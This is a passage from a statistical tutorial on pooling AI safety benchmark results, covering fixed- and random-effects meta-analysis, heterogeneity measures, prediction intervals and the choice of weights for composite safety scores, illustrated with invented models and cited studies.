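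Sometimes scores shouldn't be combined even within groups. If the sources use different response formats, if the evaluator can't rescore them, or if published scores come from different numbers of attempts, it is better to list the scores separately and describe each one. For example, averaging the four agent benchmarks hides the result that would matter most to a company whose agent reads emails from strangers. On AgentDojo, attackers succeeded every time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 40% of the time against Grok 4.20, yet Claude looks clearly safer on average, with an unsafe score of 30% compared with Grok's 46%.

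## Pooling with a random-effects model

Datasets that qualify for merging can still have different true failure rates. Model X fails 2% of the prompts in A and 30% of those in D, a gap that chance cannot explain. Meta-analysis offers two models for combining all four datasets into one figure. One assumes that the true rates are equal, and the other estimates how much they differ.

### Fixed and random effects

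Let $y_i$ be the estimate from source $i$ and $s_i$ its standard error. The *fixed-effect model* assumes that every source estimates one true value, $\theta$, and that the estimates differ only through sampling error. The most precise weighted average, $\hat\theta$, then uses the inverse of each source's variance as its weight:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2}, \qquad SE(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i}} .$$

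The *random-effects model* gives each source its own true value, $\theta_i$, and assumes that these values follow a distribution, usually a normal one:

$$y_i = \theta_i + e_i, \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2).$$

Here $e_i$ is the sampling error, $\mu$ is the centre of the distribution, and tau-squared ($\tau^2$) is the variance of the true values between sources. An estimate can now miss $\mu$ for two reasons, so its weight includes both variances:

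$$w_i^* = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}.$$

If $\tau^2$ is zero, the two models give the same answer. If $\tau^2$ is much larger than the sampling variances, all the weights are nearly equal, however many prompts each source has.

DerSimonian and Laird introduced the standard way to fit the second model in *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials* (1986). They re-examined eight medical reviews, most of which had pooled their trials without checking whether the treatment worked equally well in all of them. The treatment's effect appeared to vary in five of the reviews' nine sets of trials. Reviewers continued to make this mistake. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* found potentially moderate or large heterogeneity in 26 of 31 Cochrane reviews that used a fixed-effect model.

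### Why the scale reverses the weights

A normal distribution has no limits, but a rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Analysts therefore usually convert rates to *log-odds*. The odds are the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of safe ones, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. For $u$ unsafe responses to $n$ prompts,

$$y = \ln\frac{u}{n-u}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{u} + \frac{1}{n-u}.$$

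X gave 8 unsafe responses to the 400 prompts in A, so its log-odds are $\ln(8/392)$, or −3.89, with a variance of 0.128. The last two columns of the table show the weight each dataset would get in a fixed-effect average of the log-odds and in a fixed-effect average of the plain percentages.

| Dataset | Rate, X | Log-odds | Variance | Weight, log-odds | Weight, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
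| A | 2% | −3.89 | 0.128 | 11.4% | 81.7% |
| B | 6% | −2.75 | 0.118 | 12.3% | 10.7% |
| C | 12% | −1.99 | 0.095 | 15.3% | 3.8% |
| D | 30% | −0.85 | 0.024 | 61.0% | 3.8% |

On the log-odds scale, the average is −1.60, which converts to a rate of 16.7%, with a 95% interval of 13.7% to 20.3%. On the percentage scale, the same counts give 3.9%, with an interval of 2.6% to 5.1%, which does not overlap the first.

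The formulas for the variance explain the reversal. A rate $r$ has a sampling variance of $r(1-r)/n$, while its log-odds have a variance of about $1/[n\,r(1-r)]$. The weights are the inverses:

$$w_{\text{percentages}} = \frac{n}{r(1-r)}, \qquad w_{\text{log-odds}} = n\,r(1-r).$$

When failures are rare, $r(1-r)$ is small, so a low rate gets more weight on the percentage-point scale and less on the log-odds scale. A's rate of 2% is precise in percentage points, because the true rate is unlikely to be as high as 5%. It is imprecise as a ratio, because with only eight failures the true rate could easily be 1% or 4%, half or double the observed rate. Log-odds measure ratios, so the step from 2% to 3% is about nine times as long as the step from 30% to 31%.

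DerSimonian and Laird expected the choice of scale to matter little in comparisons of treatments, unless the rates in the control groups varied widely or were close to zero. X's rates vary widely, and one is close to zero. But the scale matters so much here mainly because the fixed-effect model is wrong for these data. If X had the same true rate on all four datasets, both scales would give roughly that rate. Because the rates differ, the pooled rate depends on the weights, and each scale gives the most weight to the dataset whose estimate is most precise on that scale. Deeks and colleagues warn that a fixed-effect summary of varied studies may describe an effect that exists in no population, and X's rate is not close to 16.7% on any of the four datasets.

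### Estimating the spread

*Cochran's Q* measures how far the estimates lie from their fixed-effect average, in units of their own sampling error:

$$Q = \sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \hat\theta)^2 .$$

If the sources differed only by chance, $Q$ would average $k-1$, where $k$ is the number of sources. For X's log-odds, $Q$ is 77.8, when chance alone would give about 3. The DerSimonian-Laird method converts the excess into a variance:

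$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum_i w_i - \sum_i w_i^2 / \sum_i w_i}\right) = \frac{77.8 - 3}{68.9 - 29.2} \approx 1.89 .$$

The standard deviation of the true log-odds, $\tau$, is therefore about 1.37. Adding $\tau^2$ (1.89) to each sampling variance makes the weights nearly equal, ranging from 24.5% for A to 25.9% for D. The centre of the distribution is then −2.35, a rate of 8.7%, with an interval of 2.4% to 27%.

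The same $Q$ gives *I-squared*, the estimated share of the observed variation that is not sampling error:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q} = \frac{77.8-3}{77.8} \approx 96\% .$$

I-squared depends on how many prompts the sources have as well as how much they differ, though people often take it as a measure of the differences alone. If each dataset were ten times as large and X's rates stayed the same, I-squared would rise to 99.6%, while tau-squared would rise only from 1.89 to 1.95. With a tenth of the prompts, I-squared would be 61%. Deeks and colleagues give rough bands, such as 75% to 100% for "considerable heterogeneity", but their guide is for randomised trials, and they advise against simple thresholds. Benchmarks with thousands of prompts will often have a very high I-squared even if their true rates differ by too little to matter.

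The *prediction interval* gives the range in which the true value for a new, similar source is expected to lie. It combines the spread between sources with the uncertainty about the centre:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-1}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE(\hat\mu)^2}.$$

The multiplier $t_{k-1}$ comes from the *t* distribution and is 3.18 for three degrees of freedom. For X, the interval runs from about 0.1% to 93%.

| Result for X | Value | What a reader learns |
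|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect estimate | 16.7% (13.7% to 20.3%) | The rate if all four sources shared one, which they clearly do not |
| Random-effects centre | 8.7% (2.4% to 27%) | The middle of the distribution of true rates, and how well the data locate it |
| Tau-squared | 1.89 | How far apart the true rates are, on the log-odds scale |
| I-squared | 96% | Sampling error explains very little of the variation |
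| Prediction interval | 0.1% to 93% | These four datasets say almost nothing about X's rate on a fifth |

The interval around the centre describes uncertainty about the average, but it is easily mistaken for the range of the sources. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) compare a real meta-analysis of eight trials with very similar results and an artificial one of 80 trials with widely varying results. Both gave the same average and standard error. If X had been tested on 100 datasets as varied as these four, the interval around 8.7% would shrink to about 7% to 11%, but 95% of the true rates would still lie between roughly 0.6% and 58%.

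### Why 8.7% is not an average rate

Converting the centre back to a percentage gives 8.7%. This is the *median* of the model's distribution of rates, so half of all similar sources should have a true rate below it. The average rate is higher because the distribution has a long tail of high rates. For example, the rates of A and D, 2% and 30%, average 16%, but their log-odds average −2.37, which converts back to 8.6%.

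To get an average rate from the model, the evaluator has to convert every possible value to a percentage first and then average:

$$\bar r = \int \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mu+\tau z)}}\;\phi(z)\,dz ,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. For X this gives 14.3%. The plain average of the four observed rates is 12.5%, and the pooled rate over all 850 prompts is 10.5%. A company that wants to know how many unsafe responses to expect needs an average, so 8.7% would be too low for its purpose. The evaluator should call 8.7% "the rate on a typical source" or simply the median.

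Working in percentages throughout would avoid this problem, but the prediction interval could then include impossible negative values. A random-effects analysis of X's plain percentages is centred on 12.1%, close to the simple average, but its prediction interval runs from −23% to 47%.

### A design effect on one source

The design effect worked out earlier for A multiplies its sampling variance by 3.4. The fixed-effect estimate rises from 16.7% to 19.7% because A loses most of its weight, but the random-effects estimate rises only from 8.7% to 9.3%. Sampling error was a small part of A's total variance in the random-effects model, so even a large correction to it makes little difference.

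The interval around the random-effects centre becomes slightly narrower, from 2.4–27% to 3.0–25%, although the data now contain less information. Because A now has a larger error, chance can explain more of the gap between A and the others, so tau-squared falls from 1.89 to 1.33. With so few sources, a narrower interval is not good evidence that the estimate has improved.

### Newer estimators

The DerSimonian-Laird method treats its estimate of tau-squared as if it were exactly right. *Random-Effects Meta-analysis of Inconsistent Effects* (Cornell, Mulrow and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can affect a conclusion by reanalysing nine trials of diuretics for preventing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. An odds ratio below 1 favours the drug.

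| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effect | 0.67 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| DerSimonian-Laird | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| Knapp-Hartung | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Profile likelihood | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.04 |
| Bayesian | 0.60 | 0.34 to 1.08 |

The first two methods show a clear benefit. The other three allow for uncertainty about tau-squared, and their intervals all include 1, the value for no effect.

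Two replacements are now common. *Restricted maximum likelihood* (REML) estimates tau-squared by repeated approximation, usually more accurately. The *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman* (HKSJ) method, a version of the Knapp-Hartung method in the table, recalculates the standard error from the observed scatter and uses the *t* distribution. Cochrane added both to its review software, RevMan, in January 2025, according to Cochrane's *Issue 5 February 2026 newsletter* (2026). RevMan now uses REML by default and prompts users to choose HKSJ when there are more than two results and the estimated tau-squared is above zero.

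X's results meet both conditions. REML lowers tau-squared to about 1.58 and leaves the pooled estimate at 8.7%. HKSJ widens the interval from 2.4–27% to about 1.2–42%. The wider interval is easier to defend, although Deeks and colleagues warn that HKSJ intervals can be too wide when there are very few studies. They advise reporting the results of both methods when there are only two or three studies, which also seems sensible for four.

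Methodologists disagree about whether a heterogeneity test should decide between fixed and random effects. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a review of statistical methods, suggests that a test based on $Q$ can guide the choice. Deeks and colleagues say that the choice should never depend on such a test. Their position is safer, because the test often misses real differences when sources are few or small. Senn criticises a similar step in a meta-analysis of the painkiller rofecoxib, which pooled trials against three kinds of comparator, including a placebo, partly because a test had found no significant difference between them. That reasoning would allow researchers to pool very different comparators whenever they had too little data to detect the differences.

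### Pooling differences between models

A single model's rate depends heavily on how hard the prompts are, much as the death rate in one arm of a trial depends on the patients. Higgins and colleagues prefer not to assume a distribution for such baseline risks, and apply random effects only to the differences between treatments. For benchmarks, that means calculating the difference between two models within each source, then pooling those differences across sources.

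| Dataset | X minus Y, percentage points | Standard error | Odds ratio, X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| B | −2 | 2.9 | 0.73 |
| C | +2 | 4.4 | 1.23 |
| D | +8 | 4.4 | 1.52 |

A negative difference, or an odds ratio below 1, means that X is safer. (These standard errors ignore the fact that both models answered the same prompts.)

Tau-squared, the variation between sources, was 1.89 for X's own log-odds but is 0.39 for the log of the odds ratio, about four fifths lower. D is hard and A is easy for both models, so this part of the variation cancels. The remaining variation is more troublesome because it changes which model looks safer.

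| Method | Percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effect | −2.4 (−4.7 to −0.2) | 1.02 (0.73 to 1.43) |
| Random effects | −0.2 (−5.0 to 4.6) | 0.84 (0.41 to 1.74) |
| Prediction interval | −14.6 to 14.2 | 0.08 to 8.6 |

An evaluator who used the fixed-effect model and percentage points would report that X is significantly safer. This result comes almost entirely from A, which has 71% of the weight. On the odds-ratio scale, D has 55% of the weight and the difference disappears. The random-effects model shows no clear difference on either scale. Its central estimates are close to "no difference", but this doesn't mean that the AI models are equally safe, because the average hides differences between them that depend on the source.

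For comparisons, Deeks and colleagues generally recommend ratios over differences in percentage points, because ratios tend to vary less between trials. They also suggest converting the result back into absolute terms for readers, which here requires the evaluator to choose a baseline failure rate. An odds ratio of 0.84 means a reduction of about 1.5 percentage points if the other model fails 10% of prompts, but only about 0.16 points if it fails 1%.

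### Whether benchmarks are a sample of anything

Researchers write benchmarks one at a time, often in response to earlier ones, rather than sampling them at random from all possible benchmarks. This raises the question of what population $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ describe. DerSimonian and Laird regarded their trials as a sample from a population of possible studies. Higgins and colleagues call that reading a common misinterpretation, since researchers also design trials in response to earlier results.

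They base the model on *exchangeability* instead. True values are exchangeable if an analyst expects them to be similar but has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect any particular one to be higher than another. This judgement depends on what the analyst knows and doesn't require random sampling.

The reply works only if no one could have guessed in advance which dataset would have the highest rate. This suite fails that condition because D is the only dataset of jailbreaks, so anyone would have guessed that its rate would be the highest. The analyst should therefore either model the type of attack or analyse D separately. The two options are equivalent here because, with only one jailbreak dataset, a term for jailbreaks would fit D exactly. Without D, tau-squared falls from 1.89 to 0.80, and the centre is 5.4%, with an interval of 1.9% to 14%.

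Exchangeability also limits a prediction interval to new sources that the analyst could not have told apart from the old ones in advance. The interval would not apply to a benchmark written next year to defeat current models, or to a company's own customers.

### Too few sources to estimate a spread

Four sources give a very poor estimate of tau-squared. The Q-profile method, which finds the values of tau-squared compatible with the observed scatter, gives a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 23 for X. A value at the lower end would mean that true rates vary moderately, while one at the upper end would mean that they range over almost the whole scale.

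This uncertainty also affects the prediction interval, and statisticians disagree about its multiplier. Higgins and colleagues originally proposed a $t$ distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom, which *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes as an ad hoc modification. Deeks and colleagues use $k-1$, and some software uses the normal distribution instead.

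| Multiplier | Prediction interval for X |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution (1.96) | 0.5% to 66% |
| *t*, three degrees of freedom (3.18) | 0.1% to 93% |
| *t*, two degrees of freedom (4.30) | 0.01% to 99% |

Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. They point out that a 95% prediction interval is supposed to cover 95% of true effects only on average, over many repeated meta-analyses. With few studies, many intervals cover nearly all true effects, while others cover far less than 95%. A reader cannot tell which kind a single published interval is.

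Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies. With four sources, an evaluator could reasonably leave the interval out and show the four rates. However, publishing the interval of 0.1% to 93% would make it clear that the data cannot support a forecast, whereas "8.7%" on its own might suggest that they can.

The objection does not justify using the fixed-effect model, which sets tau-squared to exactly zero. Zero is also an estimate of the spread, and for X it is clearly worse than 1.89. An evaluator who has other results can do better by using them to set a plausible range for tau-squared. For example, a study of 30 safety datasets would give some idea of how much rates usually vary.

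### Small, poor sources gain weight

Under random effects, a dataset's size hardly affects its weight once tau-squared is large. Suppose someone adds a fifth dataset of 20 prompts to the suite and X fails ten of them. The new dataset gets 19.1% of the weight, almost as much as A with its 400 prompts, and the random-effects estimate rises from 8.7% to 13.0%. X's failure rate over all the prompts rises only from 10.5% to 11.4%.

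This makes sense because the aim is to learn about the distribution of sources, and a fifth source adds evidence about that distribution that another 1,000 prompts in A would not. But this reasoning depends on the small source being as good as the others. If small datasets tend to be hastily made, or if their authors kept only prompts that models fail, the random-effects model will exaggerate the bias. Deeks and colleagues note that a fixed-effect analysis is less affected but also inappropriate in that situation.

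A weighting formula cannot measure a dataset's quality, so the evaluator should exclude poor datasets when selecting sources. It also helps to run the analysis with and without the smallest sources. If the result changes as much as it does here, readers need to see both versions.

### Shared prompts and judges

Both models assume that the errors of different sources are independent, and copied prompts violate this assumption. The random-effects estimate for X is 7.0% before the evaluator removes the 100 prompts that B and C took from A, and 8.7% afterward. The first estimate is lower because three of the four sources contain the same easy requests.

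Some dependence can be detected from published standard errors. The number of people in a study sets a minimum for the standard error of a log odds ratio. Senn describes how the statistician Peter Lee pointed this out and found a passive smoking study whose reported standard error was too small for its size. The same reasoning applies to a single rate $r$. Since $r(1-r)$ is never more than 1/4, the variance of the log-odds from $n$ independent prompts is at least about $4/n$, so 100 prompts cannot give a standard error much below 0.2. If a benchmark of 100 prompts reports a smaller one, its authors may have counted repeated responses as separate prompts.

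A shared judge is harder to detect because its errors can make the sources look more alike. If the judge caught 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, as assumed earlier, X's measured rates would range from 6.7% to 30.5%. The centre would rise from 8.7% to 13.8%, and tau-squared would fall from 1.89 to 0.84. The interval would narrow on the log-odds scale, so the result would look more consistent and precise but be less accurate.

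Using a different judge for each source would not solve the problem. Differences between judges would then inflate tau-squared, which DerSimonian and Laird define as covering both real variation between studies and variation in their biases. The average would be right only if the biases canceled, which Deeks and colleagues consider unlikely. The evaluator has to correct for the judge's errors before pooling, because the random-effects calculation cannot detect an error that all the sources share.

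### Hierarchical alternatives

The method so far first reduces each source to a log-odds and a variance, then pools them. This fails when a source has no unsafe responses, as often happens with safe models, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The usual fix, adding half a response to each count, is arbitrary. If X had failed none of A's 400 prompts, its log-odds after the fix would be −6.69, with a variance of about 2, and both figures would depend mostly on the added half.

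A *multilevel model* works from the individual responses instead. For prompt $j$ in group $g$ of source $i$, it might take the form

$$\ln\frac{p_{igj}}{1-p_{igj}} = \mu + \beta\,x_{igj} + a_i + b_{ig}, \qquad a_i \sim N(0,\tau^2), \quad b_{ig} \sim N(0,\omega^2),$$

where $p$ is the chance of an unsafe response and $x$ is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for a plain request. The term $a_i$ makes some sources harder than others, and $b_{ig}$ does the same for groups of related prompts within a source. One model thus handles the variation between sources, the dependence among paraphrases and the effect of jailbreaks, and zero counts need no repair. Further terms can represent judges or the models under test. Fitting it requires the log of every response.

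The model also refines each source's estimate by moving it towards the centre. In the simple case, the estimate moves by a fraction $s_i^2/(s_i^2+\tau^2)$ of the distance. For A, this fraction is 6%, so X's rate there would change from 2% to 2.2%. When the true rates vary this much, the other datasets provide very little information about X's rate on A.

Analysts often fit such models by Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a *prior*, a statement of which values of $\mu$ and $\tau$ are plausible beforehand. Every resulting interval then includes the uncertainty about tau-squared. HiBayES, a framework that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2025, applies hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations. When there are few sources, the prior strongly affects the results, even if the analyst means it to be neutral. In the diuretics example, Cornell and colleagues obtained an interval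 of 0.34 to 1.08 with one vague prior and 0.36 to 0.98 with another, so the choice of prior decided whether the drug appeared to work. An evaluator with four datasets should expect the same sensitivity and publish results for several priors.

*Robust variance estimation* is a simpler way to handle dependence. It keeps the weighted average but calculates the standard error from the total deviation within each cluster of related results, much as clustered standard errors do for prompts. If HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT all reuse AdvBench prompts, the analyst can put them in one cluster without knowing how strongly their errors correlate. The method needs many clusters, though. With X's four sources, its basic version gives an interval of 3% to 22%, narrower than the interval of 2.4% to 27% that is already known to be too narrow.

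### Random effects across 126 agent configurations

The model is easier to justify when there are many sources. For example, in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 attempts by 126 agent configurations to fix real software bugs. Each configuration paired a language model with a framework that supplied its tools and workflow. The researchers treated each configuration as one study and asked whether features of an agent's behaviour predict success. The table gives two of their results. A positive effect means that lower values of the feature were associated with success.

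| Feature | Average effect | Positive / negative | I-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | +0.320 | 111 / 4 | 91.4% |
| Error rate | +0.006 | 47 / 48 | 69.4% |

I-squared is very high for the number of turns, even though successful attempts are shorter in nearly all configurations and mainly the size of the difference varies. It is lower for the error rate, where the configurations are split almost evenly between positive and negative effects. Because I-squared doesn't show whether effects have the same direction, Ma and colleagues also reported how many were positive and how many were negative. Someone comparing two AI models across safety datasets could do the same. For X and Y, two datasets favor each model.

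They also tried to explain the differences with *meta-regression*, which predicts each source's result from its features. The choice of framework explained 64% of the variation in the effect of turns, and the family of language model explained 10%. But with 43 frameworks in the regression, some of the 64% is bound to be luck. When they shuffled the framework labels at random, the labels explained 33% of the variation on average. Only seven of the 13 features explained more variation than they usually would after shuffling. A merger of benchmarks has far fewer sources, and Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies. An evaluator who tried to explain the differences among four datasets by prompt length, age or type of harm would almost always find a feature that fits.

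Ma and colleagues describe their method as DerSimonian-Laird, but the weights in their formula are the inverse sampling variances without tau-squared, so it produces fixed-effect averages. All the configurations also worked on tasks from one benchmark, so their errors are probably not fully independent. Neither issue affects the count of positive and negative effects.

### Declining to pool

Deeks and colleagues list skipping the meta-analysis as one legitimate response to heterogeneity, particularly when studies disagree on the direction of the effect. Cornell and colleagues go further and argue that when there are too few studies to divide into groups, explaining how and why the results vary will almost always be more useful than averaging them.

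Pooling each type of outcome separately is a middle course. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 468 results from 146 studies in which people dealt with either a computer agent or another person. They criticise an earlier review for combining perceptions, feelings and task performance in a single meta-analysis. They ran 23 separate meta-analyses, each with at least five studies, and described the outcomes with too few studies without pooling them. People behaved less generously towards agents than towards humans (an effect of −0.65 standard deviations) but performed tasks equally well with either (0.01). From a single average, readers would have seen a mild general preference for humans and missed both findings.

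For X and Y, the case for a single pooled difference is weak. The sign changes between datasets, one dataset contains a different type of attack, and four sources are too few to estimate the spread. The evaluator could instead publish a *forest plot* without the usual pooled result at the bottom. The plot shows each dataset's difference as a point with its interval on a common scale, so readers could look at the datasets that match their question.

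## Choosing weights and testing the ranking

A forest plot lets readers decide how much each dataset matters, but an evaluator who publishes a single score has to decide for them, because every way of combining scores gives each dataset some influence. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre as a guide to indices that rank countries, treats all weights, including equal ones, as value judgements.

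### Three kinds of equal weight

An evaluator who wants equal weights has to choose whether to weight prompts, sources or risk categories equally. Suppose datasets A and D contain requests about crime, B about self-harm and C about privacy. The table shows the weight each dataset gets and the resulting unsafe-response rates.

| Equal weight per | A | B | C | D | Rate, X | Rate, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
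| Prompt | 47.1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 23.5% | 10.5% | 10.6% |
| Source | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Category | 22.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Model X is slightly safer when every prompt counts equally, Model Y is safer when every source counts equally, and the two tie when every category counts equally, even though each model's responses are the same in all three comparisons.

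Weighting prompts equally gives the share of the pool that a model fails. That share is useful if the pool resembles the requests the evaluator cares about. Otherwise the result depends on how many prompts each team wrote. If D had 15 more prompts and both models failed them at their usual rates for D, Y would rank first.

Giving each source equal weight measures how the model does on a typical benchmark. It stops one large dataset from dominating, but makes the result depend on how researchers divide their prompts into datasets. If D had come out as two datasets of 100 prompts each, jailbreaks would have 40% of the weight instead of 25%, and Y's lead would grow from 1 point to 2.4.

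Weighting each category equally measures how the model does across these kinds of harm. The result depends on who drew up the categories and how the evaluator combines datasets within each one. The table pools the prompts from A and D. If the two datasets counted equally within the crime category instead, Y would lead, 10.7% to 11.3%.

### Severity and exposure

Developers often average scores by category. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's own safety tests of Beam, an open-weight language model. The conversational tests cover 15 harm categories with 100 conversations each. On average, Beam refused harmful requests, or redirected the conversation to something safer, 88.9% of the time. The published category results for a competing model, Muse Glimmer, average 85.7%.

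Half of Beam's lead comes from one category, sexual content involving adults, where Beam scored 96.0% and Muse Glimmer 71.4%. Muse Glimmer did better on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, averaging 88.1% to Beam's 85.8%. It would lead overall if each of the three weapons categories counted more than about eight times as much as each of the other 12. Someone worried about mass casualties might well choose a ratio that high, but a company running a homework assistant probably would not.

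Severity weights answer "How much harm would these failures do?", and exposure weights answer "How often would users see them?" An evaluator who cares about expected harm needs both. If $p_c$ is the share of requests in category $c$, $h_c$ the harm done by one failure and $r_c$ the model's rate, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_c p_c\,h_c\,r_c}{\sum_c p_c\,h_c}.$$

Suppose the three categories are equally common in the invented suite, but a failure on crime is three times as bad as one on privacy, and a failure on self-harm is twice as bad as one on privacy. X then scores 9.7% and Y 10.0%. Now suppose a bank finds that 80% of the harmful requests to its chatbot concern privacy, with 10% in each of the other categories. If the bank weights by this mix and ignores severity, X scores 11.3% and Y 9.9%. If it also applies the severity weights, X scores 10.9% and Y 10.0%, so the bank should prefer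 Y.

Evaluators can measure exposure from usage logs, but they have to get severity weights from people. The OECD handbook describes two ways to collect them. In a *budget allocation*, experts divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. This works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, so 15 harm categories would be too many. In the *analytic hierarchy process*, experts compare indicators two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. The evaluator can then check the answers for contradictions, such as ranking fraud above privacy, privacy above hate speech and hate speech above fraud.

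The choice of weighting method can change a ranking substantially. The handbook applies five methods to an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Finland comes first under all five. South Korea comes second when the weights come from the analytic hierarchy process but fifth when they are equal, and Norway ranges from fifth to sixteenth. Norway does best under the "benefit of the doubt" method, which gives each country the weights most favorable to it. That method also puts three countries in joint first place, so it would be a poor way to choose between leading models.

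### Precision and information

Another statistical option is inverse-variance weighting, which favours the most precise estimates. It is meant for finding the best estimate of one shared rate. It is a bad way to rank models because the weights depend on each model's own results. On the percentage scale, benchmark A gets 82% of the weight for model X but only 62% for model Y, so the two models' scores combine the benchmarks in different proportions.

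The OECD warns that weights based on data quality favour whatever is easy to measure. In a safety suite, they would give less weight to harms such as manipulation, which are hard to test well.

Psychometric weights answer "Which prompts best tell these models apart?" In the item response model described earlier, a prompt's *information* is

$$I = a^2 P(1-P),$$

where $a$ is the prompt's discrimination and $P$ is the model's chance of passing. A prompt with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information about a model that passes half the time, but only 0.08 about one that passes 98% of the time. This makes information a good guide to shortening a test. As a measure of importance it fails, because a request for nerve-agent instructions that every model refuses would get almost no weight, although a failure on it would be very serious.

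Factor analysis and principal components both give little weight to an indicator that does not correlate with the others. Safety benchmarks appear to measure at least two separate things, so weighting them by the strongest factor would largely leave out the rest.

### Six scores and fewer than two axes

Equal weights can also count one ability twice when two benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measures this overlap for 22 benchmarks of coding, reasoning, knowledge and other abilities, none of which is a safety benchmark.

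Their measure is *effective dimensionality* (ED), which estimates how many independent directions of difference a set of scores contains. To calculate it for a leaderboard, the evaluator makes a table with one row per benchmark and one column per model, and subtracts each row's average. Principal component analysis then finds the independent directions along which the models differ. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$,

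$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

ED is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and $K$ if it is spread equally over $K$ directions. For two benchmarks with equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the variances along the two directions are proportional to $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$, and the formula reduces to $2/(1+\rho^2)$. ED is therefore 2 for two uncorrelated benchmarks and 1.04 for two with a correlation of 0.96.

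Sha and Zhao applied this to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 models. The leaderboard's ED was about 1.7. Two of the six benchmarks, BBH (reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge), had a rank correlation of 0.96, and it stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven groups of models they checked. With equal weights, whatever those two benchmarks have in common gets a third of the total weight instead of a sixth.

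They also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for the six benchmarks and recorded how often the top model differed from the top model under equal weights.

| How the weights vary | Leader changes |
|---|---|
| Stay close to equal | 12% |
| Every possible set equally likely | 38% |
| One or two benchmarks usually dominate | 63% |

The middle row is the headline figure, and 23 different models reached first place in those draws. This test is fairly severe, since the largest of the six weights in a draw averages about 41%. But the leader's position was fragile even when the weights stayed nearly equal, and it ranked only 441st on MATH, one of the six benchmarks.

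Removing MMLU-Pro changed the ED by less than 0.02, so the remaining five benchmarks capture almost everything it measures. Yet its removal dropped the top-ranked model to fourth place. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. A redundant benchmark can affect the ranking because it adds weight to an ability that other benchmarks already measure.

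Categories can be redundant too. The scores for MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects have an ED of only 1.1. An evaluator who weights the subjects equally may therefore be counting roughly one ability 14 times.

ED depends on which models are in the table, and two abilities that rise together in current models may not do so in later ones. It overstates the number of dimensions when the scores are pass or fail. It also ignores the sign of a correlation. Judging by the correlations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the over-refusal test OR-Bench-Hard have an ED of about 1.35, which would suggest near-perfect redundancy. But models that do well on the first two tend to do badly on the third. The evaluator therefore needs to check that the correlations are positive before averaging benchmarks with an ED close to 1.

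*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found similar redundancy among tests of AI agents. The researchers ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each model with two sets of supporting software, and one shared factor explained most of the variation. They then selected benchmarks one at a time to add as much new information as possible. After they had selected 12, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of them. Eight models are too few to establish exactly how many benchmarks are needed. StrongREJECT, a safety dataset, was among the benchmarks that added independent information, so a suite of capability tests would probably not make it redundant.

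A high correlation between two measures does not always justify cutting their weight. The OECD gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. The correlation was 0.88, but someone could reasonably want to count both. For safety datasets, the evaluator should read the prompts. Two datasets can share one weight if their prompts ask for the same kinds of harm in the same way, but each should have its own if one covers fraud and the other self-harm.

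### When two benchmarks pull apart

A composite also has trouble when benchmarks correlate negatively. Sha and Zhao prove a limit on how well one score can follow two of them. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be scores with a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. Their sum has a covariance of $1+\rho$ with each score and a variance of $2+2\rho$, so its correlation with each is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

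Shifting weight towards one of the two benchmarks raises the composite's correlation with that benchmark but lowers its correlation with the other. Equal weights therefore make the lower of the two correlations as high as possible.

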